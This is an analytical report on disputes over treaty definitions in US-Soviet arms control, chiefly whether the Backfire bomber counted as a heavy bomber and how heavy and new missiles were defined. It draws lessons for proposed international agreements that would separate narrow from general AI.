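# Treaty definitional disputes, from the Backfire bomber to the boundary between narrow and general AI

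## What treaty definitions do and why they are fought over

Treaty definitional disputes are disagreements between states about which weapons an arms control agreement covers. They recurred throughout US-Soviet nuclear negotiations. The best known concerned the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the United States wanted to count as an intercontinental weapon, over Soviet objections. Similar disputes are likely over artificial intelligence (AI), because several writers have proposed international agreements that would permit AI systems built for one task and restrict those competent at many.

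A treaty against "dangerous weapons" would bind nobody, because each government considers its own arsenal defensive and satellites can't measure danger. So negotiators choose a class of object, describe it by features that both sides can check, and limit the number each side may own. For example, the drafters of SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, wanted to limit launchers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They defined "intercontinental" by the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The National Academies' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which prints the treaty text, gives this distance as 5,500 km. Whatever it carried, a land-based missile was an ICBM, and its launcher counted toward the limit,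 only if it could fly farther than that.

A state can gain a great deal when its weapons fall outside a treaty's definition. Suppose both sides accept a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, which was SALT II's initial limit. A state that gets 200 of its bombers classed as something else can keep 2,600 weapons and still comply. If it also gets 200 of its rival's other aircraft classed as bombers, a rival already at the ceiling has to scrap 200 launchers or bombers.

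The Soviet SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, so it fell outside SALT II's ceilings, but it appeared to share a number of components with an ICBM, the SS-16. According to a history of the talks on the Federation of American Scientists' website, deployments of the two would have been very hard to tell apart by satellite. The United States therefore sought a ban on the SS-16, and the Soviet side agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, or to build its third stage.

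### The weapons and how each side watched them

ICBMs are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are their counterparts at sea. Around 1970 the United States began fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. By 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had flight-tested ICBMs with as many as ten warheads and SLBMs with as many as fourteen, so the number of missiles had become a poor guide to the number of warheads.

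Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the device that releases them, and its decoys. A missile with spare throw-weight can later carry more or bigger warheads. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the huge throw-weight of some Soviet missiles worried Americans during the first round of talks, who thought it might threaten even US missiles in hardened silos.

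Bombers are harder to define by range, because how far an aircraft can fly depends on its load, altitude and speed, and on whether it is refueled in flight. The strategic arms treaties used the category of heavy bomber, which covered aircraft that counted because they could attack the other side's homeland. SALT II defined the category partly by naming existing aircraft, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, and partly by including future types that could do the same job as well or better.

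Each side had to check compliance with these definitions from a distance, since neither round of SALT gave inspectors access to the other side's territory. Each government relied on its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. These included receivers for telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back during a test flight. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Relying on satellites and sensors pushed negotiators towards limiting objects that are large and hard to conceal. A satellite can photograph a silo but not a warhead under a nose cone, which partly explains why the agreements of the 1970s limited launchers but, as Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, did not limit deployed warheads.

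### From SALT I to START I

When the talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles on the way, while the United States had more long-range bombers and a lead in warheads. In May 1972 President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

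Those figures look less lopsided in light of what the agreement left out. The Interim Agreement covered neither bombers nor warhead numbers, so both sides remained free to increase them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and both did. The United States was already putting MIRVs on its missiles when the agreement was signed, and by 1979 the Soviet Union had four types of MIRVed missile. Mobile ICBMs also escaped the freeze. The Soviet Union argued that neither side had any to freeze, and the American delegation could only declare that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

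In November 1974 President Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok and settled the outline of a successor agreement. Each side could have 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which 1,320 could be systems with MIRVs. Equal totals made definitions matter more, because a side could no longer offset a disputed weapon with a higher number elsewhere. Disagreements over how to treat cruise missiles and whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber then held up the treaty. In March 1977 the Carter administration offered the Soviets either deeper cuts or a deal along Vladivostok lines that left both questions for a later round. Moscow rejected both offers.

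Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The ceiling of 2,400 was to fall to 2,250 in the course of 1981, with lower limits within it, the lowest being 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay consideration of the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Each government nevertheless announced that it would keep to the unratified treaty's terms as long as the other did.

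How well the United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II is disputed, though "largely observed" is probably the fairest description. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) reports that both states honoured the terms until 1986, but it also lists President Reagan's grounds for giving up the treaty that year. He accused the Soviets of exceeding the ceiling on delivery vehicles, encrypting telemetry, and deploying a second new type of ICBM where the treaty allowed one. The last charge depended on what "new type" meant.

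START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, followed on 31 July 1991. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, and Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan took on its obligations. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, according to *START I*, a short guide from a University of Illinois physics course. The treaty's counting rules determined the number of accountable warheads, which could differ from the number actually loaded. Before the treaty, each side had held between 10,000 and 12,000 warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). START I also added on-site inspections to satellite monitoring. It lapsed in December 2009. Its eventual successor, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their nuclear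 forces.

### Violation, design, bargaining and reinterpretation

Politicians have used the word "cheating" for most kinds of sharp practice over these treaties. The word covers four acts that call for different remedies, and only one of them, a violation, breaks the rule.

The clearest violation of the period was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences, and the United States argued that the radar could form part of one. The Soviet Union offered to turn the radar into a space research centre before it agreed to dismantle the disputed parts. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that it "constituted an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

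Designing to the line means building a weapon that sits just inside the permitted category, which was common under the naval treaties between the world wars. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set separate limits for cruisers with guns above 155 mm and cruisers with guns of that size or less, and Japan had no room left for the larger-gunned kind. According to Navypedia, a naval reference site, the Japanese staff adapted the drawings of a heavy cruiser they had abandoned because of the treaty into the Mogami class, with fifteen guns of exactly 155 mm. They had 50,955 tons available for new cruisers and planned six ships totalling 50,900. NavWeaps, a site on naval guns, records that Japan replaced the guns with 8-inch ones in 1939–40, after the treaty limits had lapsed. The finished ships weighed more than Japan had declared, so the class is also partly an example of violating the tonnage limits.

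States bargain over a definition before it is settled. At the start of SALT I, each side proposed a reasonable definition of "strategic" that favored its own forces. The Soviet delegation wanted the word to mean any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have included American bombers on aircraft carriers and in Europe, but not Soviet intermediate-range missiles pointed at Western Europe, which could not reach America. The American delegation wanted "strategic" to mean intercontinental, which would have excluded its own forward-based aircraft.

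A party can also bargain by refusing to define a term. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* accuses the Soviets of leaving terms in SALT I vague to protect weapons they were about to test. Heritage was a conservative critic of the whole process, and its charge concerns motive, which is hard to prove. But both sides did have an incentive to leave things undefined. The 1972 agreement set no limit on warhead numbers, which suited an American MIRV programme already under way.

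Governments can reinterpret a treaty's definitions after signing it. The parties to the ABM Treaty agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based defences, and for years the US government read this as a complete ban. In 1985, with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) under way, lawyers at the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that the ban did not cover developing and testing systems based on "new physical concepts". They could point to the treaty's definition of an ABM system, which refers to the technology of 1972, and they said the Soviets had refused an American proposal to ban exotic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

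The timing of the Reagan administration's new reading of the ABM Treaty weakens the case for it. Reagan's national security adviser wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (McFarlane, 1985) that the reading "came to light" as officials explored the treaty and its negotiating record to find the boundaries of the SDI research programme. Reagan said that the narrow reading "could interfere with and set us back" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

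In the rest of this report, gaming a definition means following the wording of a rule while gaining what the rule was meant to prevent. A state can do this by design, by interpretation, or by labelling, which means giving a restricted thing a permitted name. Neither plain violations nor bargaining count as gaming, though bargaining often determines how much room there will be for gaming later.

### The proposed line between narrow and general AI

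Narrow AI is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. A program that plays Go is the standard example. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023) says that if people can specify a task precisely, for example with a score that a computer can calculate, they can probably train a machine to do it, generally better than a person would. General AI is competent across many unrelated tasks, including ones for which nobody specifically trained it. Most people would agree that the Go program is narrow, but disagreement begins over how small a "small family of tasks" must be.

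Foundation models make the boundary between narrow and general AI harder to define. Developers train these models on broad data, such as a large part of the text on the internet, and then adapt them to many tasks. Adapting a model may require further training on specialised examples, or only written instructions. One model can therefore underlie a translation service, a programming assistant and a tool that summarises intelligence reports, each of which looks narrow to its users.

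Some proposals avoid having to judge competence by measuring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and by the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty can set a limit on this number, as it can on a missile's range, but compute measures an input to the model rather than a capability.

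Aguirre argues that humanity should not build superhuman general-purpose AI, and the campaign site for his later essay, Keep the Future Human, promises the benefits of "Tool AI" instead. Draft agreements take a similar approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines limits on computing power with a ban on human-level AI, while *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would exempt systems suited to a single task, such as climate modelling or the search for new medicines. Such an exemption is a carve-out, which permits a listed activity that the agreement would otherwise restrict. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) models an AI treaty on past arms control agreements and concedes that verifiers would have trouble telling benign AI from dangerous AI.

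Such an agreement would recreate the incentive that kept negotiators arguing over the Backfire for years. A state could go on improving its model only if the model counted as narrow. The record of arms treaties may show how states would game that line. The hardest case is likely to be a single military foundation model that reads satellite images, plans supply routes and helps select targets, because the government that owns it could truthfully describe each of those uses as narrow.

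## The Backfire bomber and the meaning of "heavy bomber"

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, was a twin-engined Soviet bomber whose wings swept back for high-speed flight. The Tupolev bureau designed it for medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, and neither job required it to cross an ocean. But it was large, at nearly two-thirds the weight of the American B-1, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study Croker wrote in 1979–80 as a US Air Force colonel. Early Backfires also had a probe for refueling in flight. American officials argued with the Soviets, and with one another, about whether it could attack the United States.

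Whether the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber mattered to both sides because it affected how many weapons the Soviet Union would have to scrap under SALT II. When Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 SLBM launchers and 156 heavy bombers, according to the figures printed with the treaty in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The total of 2,504 was already 104 above the initial ceiling of 2,400. The Soviets had also built about 130 Backfires by then, according to a count from satellite photographs in the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983). If those had counted as heavy bombers, Moscow would have had to scrap about 130 more launchers or bombers, plus another for each new Backfire.

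### SALT II's four tests

Under Article II(3) of SALT II, a type of aircraft could count as a heavy bomber in four ways:

- (a) The treaty named it. The named types were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which Western governments called the Bear and the Bison.
- (b) It was a future type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to" the named ones.
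- (c) It carried cruise missiles with a range above 600 km.
- (d) It carried ballistic missiles with a range above 600 km, for launch from the air against targets on the surface.

The Backfire was not on the list in (a). Test (d) did not cover it either, since both governments declared that they had no air-launched ballistic missiles. The relevant weapons for test (c) were the Backfire's AS-4 and AS-6 missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) gives their operational range as 150 nautical miles, or about 280 km, but adds that the maximum was reportedly much greater.

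Test (c) did worry the White House. In November 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked whether a Backfire with long-range conventional cruise missiles would escape the limits. American analysts could hardly have told those missiles from nuclear ones. Carter had wanted to exempt conventional cruise missiles, which would have suited American plans, but Croker reports that he gave up the exemption to close this loophole.

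That left test (b), the only one that depended on how well an aircraft could do a heavy bomber's job. The test applied "in the future", and the Backfire, which was not on the list of current heavy bombers, was not obviously a future type either, since it had been in service since 1974. The article also did not define "similar or superior". In an agreed statement that the National Academies print beneath the article, the two governments deferred the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with questions about the treaty.

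General George Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already used almost the same words about the Backfire. He argued that its capabilities were "similar or superior" to those of aircraft both sides accepted as heavy bombers. His best comparison was the Bison, which counted as a heavy bomber and, according to the Heritage Foundation, carried a payload similar to the Backfire's. The Soviets answered that the Backfire was a medium-range aircraft with a different job. Both arguments fit the word "mission", which can mean what an aircraft can do or what its owner keeps it for.

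### From photographs to a range estimate

An aircraft's range is the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out. Its radius of action is the distance it can fly out and still return, which is at most half the range. Published figures for the Backfire are hard to compare partly because some give the range and others the radius. A table from a 1975 defence magazine, which the Heritage Foundation reprinted, lists a radius of 6,000 km. That implies a range of at least 12,000 km, well above even the US Air Force's estimate.

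An American satellite first photographed the Backfire at its factory in Kazan in August 1969. By the mid-1970s the best satellites could pick out details smaller than 30 cm, so analysts could measure the width of a fuselage. They could check their measurements against the known dimensions of a Tupolev-95 at the same airfield. They also had a 15-pound model of the Backfire B (the main production version), described in the CIA's *Three-Dimensional Model Announcement*. They used the aircraft's outside dimensions to estimate the volume inside, and the volume to estimate how much fuel it could hold.

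Fuel alone doesn't determine range. The standard formula for a jet in cruising flight, the Breguet equation, is:

range = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

Here V is the speed, c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, and L/D is the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's drag. W₁ is the weight at the start of the cruise and W₂ is the weight once the fuel is gone. A satellite photograph is fairly useful for estimating the volume available for fuel, but much less useful for estimating c and L/D.

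The 1975 table gives an empty weight of 52 tonnes, a payload of 10 tonnes and a fuel load of 68 tonnes. W₁/W₂ is then 130/62, and its logarithm is 0.74. In 1992 a Tupolev fact sheet gave the fuel load as 54 tonnes, which makes the ratio 116/62 and the logarithm 0.63. Overestimating the fuel by 14 tonnes would therefore have raised the estimated range by about 18 percent. The Air Force's estimate was about 46 percent too high. If the Air Force used a fuel figure like the one in the 1975 table, its other assumptions must have raised the estimate by roughly another 24 percent.

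The Backfire's range also depended heavily on how it was flown. It would go farthest if it cruised at high altitude below the speed of sound all the way. Flying low to avoid radar or dashing at supersonic speed would burn far more fuel, and its swing wings suggested that its designers had such flights in mind. In the 1975 table, the radius falls from 6,000 km to 4,250 km if the aircraft flies at low level near the target. The Air Force assumed a subsonic, high-altitude flight throughout, which was a legitimate way to estimate the aircraft's maximum range but a poor guide to what the Soviets had built it for.

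### The estimates of 1976

In the early 1970s most Western estimates of the Backfire's range roughly agreed. In 1976 the CIA produced a much lower one, and Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, wrote to complain. He asked why the CIA alone should be right when two American aerospace companies, the Royal Air Force and the Air Force's own technology division had all produced higher estimates.

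CIA officials replied that the earlier estimates all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were a more powerful version of a supersonic airliner's, and that the aircraft took off and cruised under the best aerodynamic conditions. New intelligence had undermined those assumptions, though The Space Review could not establish from the declassified papers what that intelligence was. This was a good reply, because several estimates that share a mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one. Keegan also argued that the Backfire B's larger wing gave it more range than the first version. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study that found the extra drag cancelled the benefit.

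The CIA probably cut its estimate of the Backfire's range by about 1,200 nautical miles, though the size of the cut is uncertain. Croker reports that early American analysis put the range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, and the CIA's figure that December was roughly 1,200 nautical miles lower. The Space Review gives 1,200 nautical miles as the new range itself, which can't be right because the December figure was about three times as long.

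That December the intelligence agencies set out their disagreement in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the president. The CIA and the State Department estimated the bomber's unrefuelled range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (about 6,530 to 7,690 km), while the Air Force estimated it at 5,400 (about 10,000 km). The CIA and State considered its capabilities against the United States "marginal"; the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) considered them "significant".

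After the Cold War, the Backfire's true range became known to be about 3,700 nautical miles (6,850 km), near the bottom of the CIA's estimates. Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, two journalists at the British magazine *Flight International*, had come close to the answer in the late 1970s. They used a drawing device to trace a grainy published photograph of a Backfire in flight and worked out the aircraft's volume. They noticed that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel and that tanks too far forward would upset the aircraft's balance. They estimated that it held 50 tonnes of fuel, within 8 percent of the figure on Tupolev's fact sheet.

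### Accusations of slanting

Each camp accused the other of distorting the numbers. In August 1976 a column, filed by the agency as the CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976), called the new CIA report "politically convenient" for an administration that wanted to leave the Backfire uncounted. It also reported that the CIA had roughly halved its estimate, which looks like an exaggeration. Filed with the column is a note to the White House from George Bush, then the CIA's director, saying that such articles made him "want to climb a wall". In September *Aviation Week* alleged that officials had manipulated the intelligence. Bush answered that he had never received a suggestion to slant it and would never entertain one. His reply is among the papers filed with *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (Bush, 1976).

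The CIA's lower figure suited an administration that wanted a deal, but it was also close to correct, which is a better defence of the estimate than Bush's indignation.

The accusation against the Air Force is more specific but second-hand. Sweetman says an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, the aerospace company, told him that the company's analysts had reached numbers like his own while working for the CIA. According to the engineer, Keegan threatened to interfere with McDonnell Douglas's contract for the F-15 fighter unless the team changed its results, and the company's chief executive refused. The Space Review repeats the story and treats political pressure as one cause of the long estimate. The accusation rests on one man's account, passed on decades later, so it remains an allegation.

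A less dramatic explanation may be enough. The intelligence scholar Robert Clark argues that analysts expected a new Soviet intercontinental bomber and picked out evidence that supported this. An American aircraft the Backfire's size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used fuel less efficiently. Clark also writes that the CIA and the Air Force hired separate teams at McDonnell Douglas, which reached different answers. The Space Review found no evidence of an Air Force team, but Croker mentions one McDonnell Douglas study in St. Louis and another that the DIA requested from the company's California office, so Clark may be partly right about the separate teams.

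As late as March 1977, American negotiators still took the official position, which suited them, that the Backfire was comparable to the Bison and should count as a heavy bomber. The CIA no longer believed the range estimate behind that comparison, but it had not made its new estimate public.

In 1976 the Ford administration brought in a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to review the CIA's data on Soviet forces. The panel compared existing estimates of the Backfire's range but made none of its own. It did predict that the Soviets would have 500 Backfires by 1984. The Space Review gives the actual number as 235, which seems slightly low because the CIA report counts 253 built by July 1983. Team B's forecast was about twice the real number on either figure. Total production was still just short of 500 when it ended in 1993.

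Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report, with an introduction that faults US analysts for viewing each Soviet programme in isolation. Whatever its general merit, that criticism lends little support to Team B's case on the Backfire, because bombers that needed refuelling for a round trip to America would have needed tankers, and the Soviets were not expanding their small tanker force to match.

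### Why the talks stopped trying to define the category

Paul Nitze, the Defense Department's representative on the US delegation, first tried to include the Backfire in the discussion of heavy bombers in 1973. Henry Kissinger had the delegation drop it. After the Vladivostok summit of November 1974, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111, a smaller American bomber, would count as a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a presidential hopeful and a leading critic of the talks, wanted about 50 Backfires counted. Kissinger then allowed the delegation to raise the aircraft in Geneva. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the chief negotiator to "try it anyway", according to Croker, which suggests he did not expect much.

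The American draft of March 1975 included the Backfire, which the Soviet draft of February had left out. A working group on definitions tried to settle what a heavy bomber was, but by May its arguments had become so bitter that the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his side to stop trying. The two governments argued for four more years about whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber, although they had given up defining the term.

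Washington weakened Johnson's case by not wanting to discuss refuelling. Even by the lowest range estimate, a refuelled Backfire would have had considerable intercontinental capability, and every Backfire that analysts had seen by 1976 had a refuelling probe. But American bombers relied heavily on tankers, and Washington wanted to keep its tanker fleet out of the talks. It therefore sent its negotiators estimates for unrefuelled flight only, which left the American case dependent on the Backfire's unrefuelled range, a figure the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about.

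In any case, the probe was weaker evidence than it looked. SALT II recorded 31 Soviet Bisons in use as tankers. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation put the number at 45 to 50 and warned of a new tanker based on the Ilyushin-76 transport, with at least 200 aircraft planned, though not all as tankers. A large force of these tankers would have settled the argument in the critics' favor, but no such force appeared during the dispute.

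The two governments had swapped the positions on the word "strategic" that they took at the start of SALT I, and the Americans now argued that what a weapon could hit should decide the matter. Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor as defense secretary, said the Backfire could cover virtually all of the United States on one-way flights ending in third countries. The Soviets replied that it was a medium-range bomber. American officials knew that if capability were the test for both sides, Moscow could demand that the FB-111 and American aircraft in Europe count as well.

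In January 1976 Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count all later ones. He then offered a cap of 275 Backfires until 1982, in exchange for Soviet acceptance of some American cruise missiles at sea. Neither offer produced an agreement. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, cared more about protecting the cruise missile than about counting the Backfire. By then the Pentagon's SALT staff called the aircraft "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". Brown also doubted that the Soviets would ever give way. Brezhnev had given two American administrations his personal word that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber.

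In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a letter of assurances outside the treaty. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to "count or counter" the Backfire. Carter's staff suggested building an American equivalent. The Joint Chiefs disliked the idea, but Carter reserved the right to build one.

### The Soviet statement of June 1979

On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing in Vienna, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that described the Tu-22M as a medium-range bomber. In it, the Soviet side said it did not intend to give the aircraft the ability to operate at intercontinental distances. It would not increase the aircraft's radius of action enough to let it strike US territory, and it did not intend to provide that ability in any other way, "including by in-flight refueling". It also would not raise production above "the present rate".

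The statement contained no number for that rate. Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the rate was thirty aircraft a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The quarrel lasted into the next day, when Carter pounded the table and warned that the Soviets were putting the summit at risk. Brezhnev threw up his hands and agreed that it was thirty. According to Croker, he added, "Another Soviet concession!"

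Carter replied that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the obligations under the treaty. The White House later told the Senate that he had also warned in Vienna that any significant upgrade of the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. The Soviets answered that American interpretations of their statement did not bind them.

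Senators first asked whether the statement was legally binding, and the State Department's lawyers said it was. Many senators were unconvinced, because the version attached to the treaty was an English text that only the American secretary of state had signed. In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to make ratification depend on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was binding. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one.

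The more serious criticism concerned the substance of the assurance. A draft report of the Senate Armed Services Committee argued that it was "false" because Brezhnev had promised not to give the Backfire capabilities that the United States knew it already had. The aircraft had carried a refuelling probe since the first production version. Studies for the US government had found that it could just about reach the United States on a one-way flight at high altitude and land in a neutral third country. Such a flight depends on the aircraft's range, while Brezhnev's promise about striking US territory concerned its radius.

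A range of 3,700 nautical miles allows a radius of up to about 1,850. Croker mentions reports of Backfire flights from Anadyr, on the Bering Sea. An aircraft with that radius could have struck much of Alaska from there and returned. Taken literally, Brezhnev's promise was not to extend the aircraft's reach to American territory, but part of that territory was already within reach.

State Department officials defended the treaty by arguing that the limit on Backfire production was a real concession and that nothing stopped the United States from building a similar aircraft. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought it would be a mistake to hold up a treaty over an aircraft the Soviets would never agree to count. Senator Sam Nunn, whose vote both sides wanted, thought the Backfire was far from the most dangerous issue in the treaty, because it was too slow for a first strike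 and more useful to the Soviets in Europe and at sea.

The defenders were probably right about the military balance, but the critics were right about the wording, which was easier for a sceptical senator to explain to voters.

The production limit was at least something the United States could check. The CIA report was a response to worries that the Soviets had gone above 30. Analysts reviewed photographs of the factory, test centres and air bases from each June and July. They found 30 new aircraft in the year to July 1980, then 31, 31 and 30. That makes 122 in four years, an average of 30.5. (The Space Review gives 30.5 as the figure for 1982–83 alone, when the count was 30.)

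Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would be cause to abandon the treaty. The answer would have mattered in two of the four years, though an excess of one aircraft could easily come from the dates of the photographs. The factory had built only 22 Backfires in the twelve months before the pledge, down from 31 the year before, so a promise not to exceed "the present rate" left room for production to rise by more than a third from its latest level.

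### START I's 8,000 km line

START I defined heavy bombers by numerical limits instead of by "mission". A new type of bomber counted as heavy if its range exceeded 8,000 km, or if it was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. The bomber's range meant the distance it could fly without refuelling, carrying 7,500 kg on a set flight profile. The American commentary on the treaty, online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains these terms. Fixing the load and the flight profile settled two of the assumptions on which the CIA and the Air Force had disagreed.

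The table applies this test and several others to the Backfire. The 6,000 km line is a Heritage Foundation rule of thumb for strategic bombers, and the 5,500 km line is the one SALT II used for ICBMs. The 1976 estimates did not follow START's rules on load and flight profile, so the last row is approximate.

| Test | CIA and State, 6,530–7,690 km | Air Force, 10,000 km | Later known, about 6,850 km |
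|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (a): named type | Not heavy | Not heavy | Not heavy |
| SALT II (b): "similar or superior" | No agreed criteria | No agreed criteria | No agreed criteria |
| SALT II (c) and (d): missiles above 600 km | Not heavy | Not heavy | Not heavy |
| Rule of thumb: 6,000 km | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| One-way flight of 5,500 km | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Return flight over that distance, 11,000 km | Not heavy | Not heavy | Not heavy |
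| START I: 8,000 km | Not heavy | Heavy | Not heavy |

The CIA's and the Air Force's range estimates lead to different answers only in the last row. If the threshold is a range of 6,000 km, the Backfire is a heavy bomber even on the CIA's lowest estimate, and if a heavy bomber must be able to return home, the Backfire isn't one even on the Air Force's estimate. Officials spent years on the question of how far the aircraft could fly, but deciding whether a one-way flight counted would have settled more.

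START's drafters also planned for future aircraft like the Backfire. They presumed any bomber to be heavy if its outline, seen from directly overhead, covered more than 310 square metres, a figure they chose to catch new types about the Backfire's size. A satellite photograph shows this outline directly, with no guesswork about fuel tanks or engines. The burden of proof now fell on the owner, which knew the aircraft's real range and could escape the presumption only by satisfying the other side that the aircraft had neither the range nor the missiles of a heavy bomber.

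The treaty made an exception for bombers built only for work at sea. The United States wanted this exception for a successor to its P-3 patrol aircraft. It did not extend to aircraft with long-range nuclear cruise missiles or to versions of an existing heavy bomber, so a government could not exempt a heavy bomber just by relabeling it as a naval one.

None of this applied to the Backfire. The range test was for new types, and the treaty listed the existing heavy bombers by name. American negotiators tried again to have the Backfire included, and the Soviets again refused. The Americans agreed to leave it out in return for another declaration, which the Soviet foreign minister handed over on 31 July 1991. The Soviets promised not to give the aircraft an intercontinental capability in any manner, including by equipping it for refuelling in flight, and to keep no more than 300 Backfires in the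 air force and 200 in the navy.

This time the two governments agreed on the declaration's legal status in advance. It was "politically binding", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, so the United States could not enforce it under international law. Its limits barely constrained the Soviets, since they allowed 500 aircraft in total, slightly more than the factory ever built.

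## Heavy missiles, new missile types and the five percent rule

The Backfire argument lasted for years partly because a bomber's "mission" depends in part on what its owner wants it for. The SALT negotiators tried to avoid such arguments over missiles by comparing physical measurements. They came to treat a missile as "heavy" if it was heavier than a particular existing missile, and as "new" if it differed by more than a set amount from the missiles already tested. (Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide how much change turns a modified AI model into a new one.) Comparing measurements keeps intentions out of the definition, but both sides have to agree on which missile to compare with and be able to measure it.

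### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of ICBM launchers but let each side modernise the missiles inside them. With no other limit, a state could have kept the same number of silos and put a much bigger missile in each. Article II therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. But the agreement's text, given in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, does not define "heavy".

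The two delegations did agree that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, and their heads accepted that this meant by no more than 10–15 percent. That still left the permitted increase in volume unclear, because a silo has both a diameter and a depth. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the increase to 52 percent. SALT II settled the matter by limiting the growth in volume to 32 percent, however the owner divided it between diameter and depth.

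The Soviets would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. On 26 May 1972, the day of the signing, the American delegation recorded its regret and issued its own definition. The United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The delegation added that the United States expected the Soviets to take this into account, but the statement bound only the United States.

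The Soviets refused because they wanted to keep the option of deploying a new missile, the SS-19, as a light one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The SS-19 was larger and much more capable than the SS-11, the light missile it replaced. Most SS-11s carried one warhead, and some carried three that could not be aimed separately. An SS-19 could carry six MIRVs. By 1986 the Soviets had 360 SS-19s, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in that year's SIPRI yearbook. Together, those missiles could deliver 2,160 warheads.

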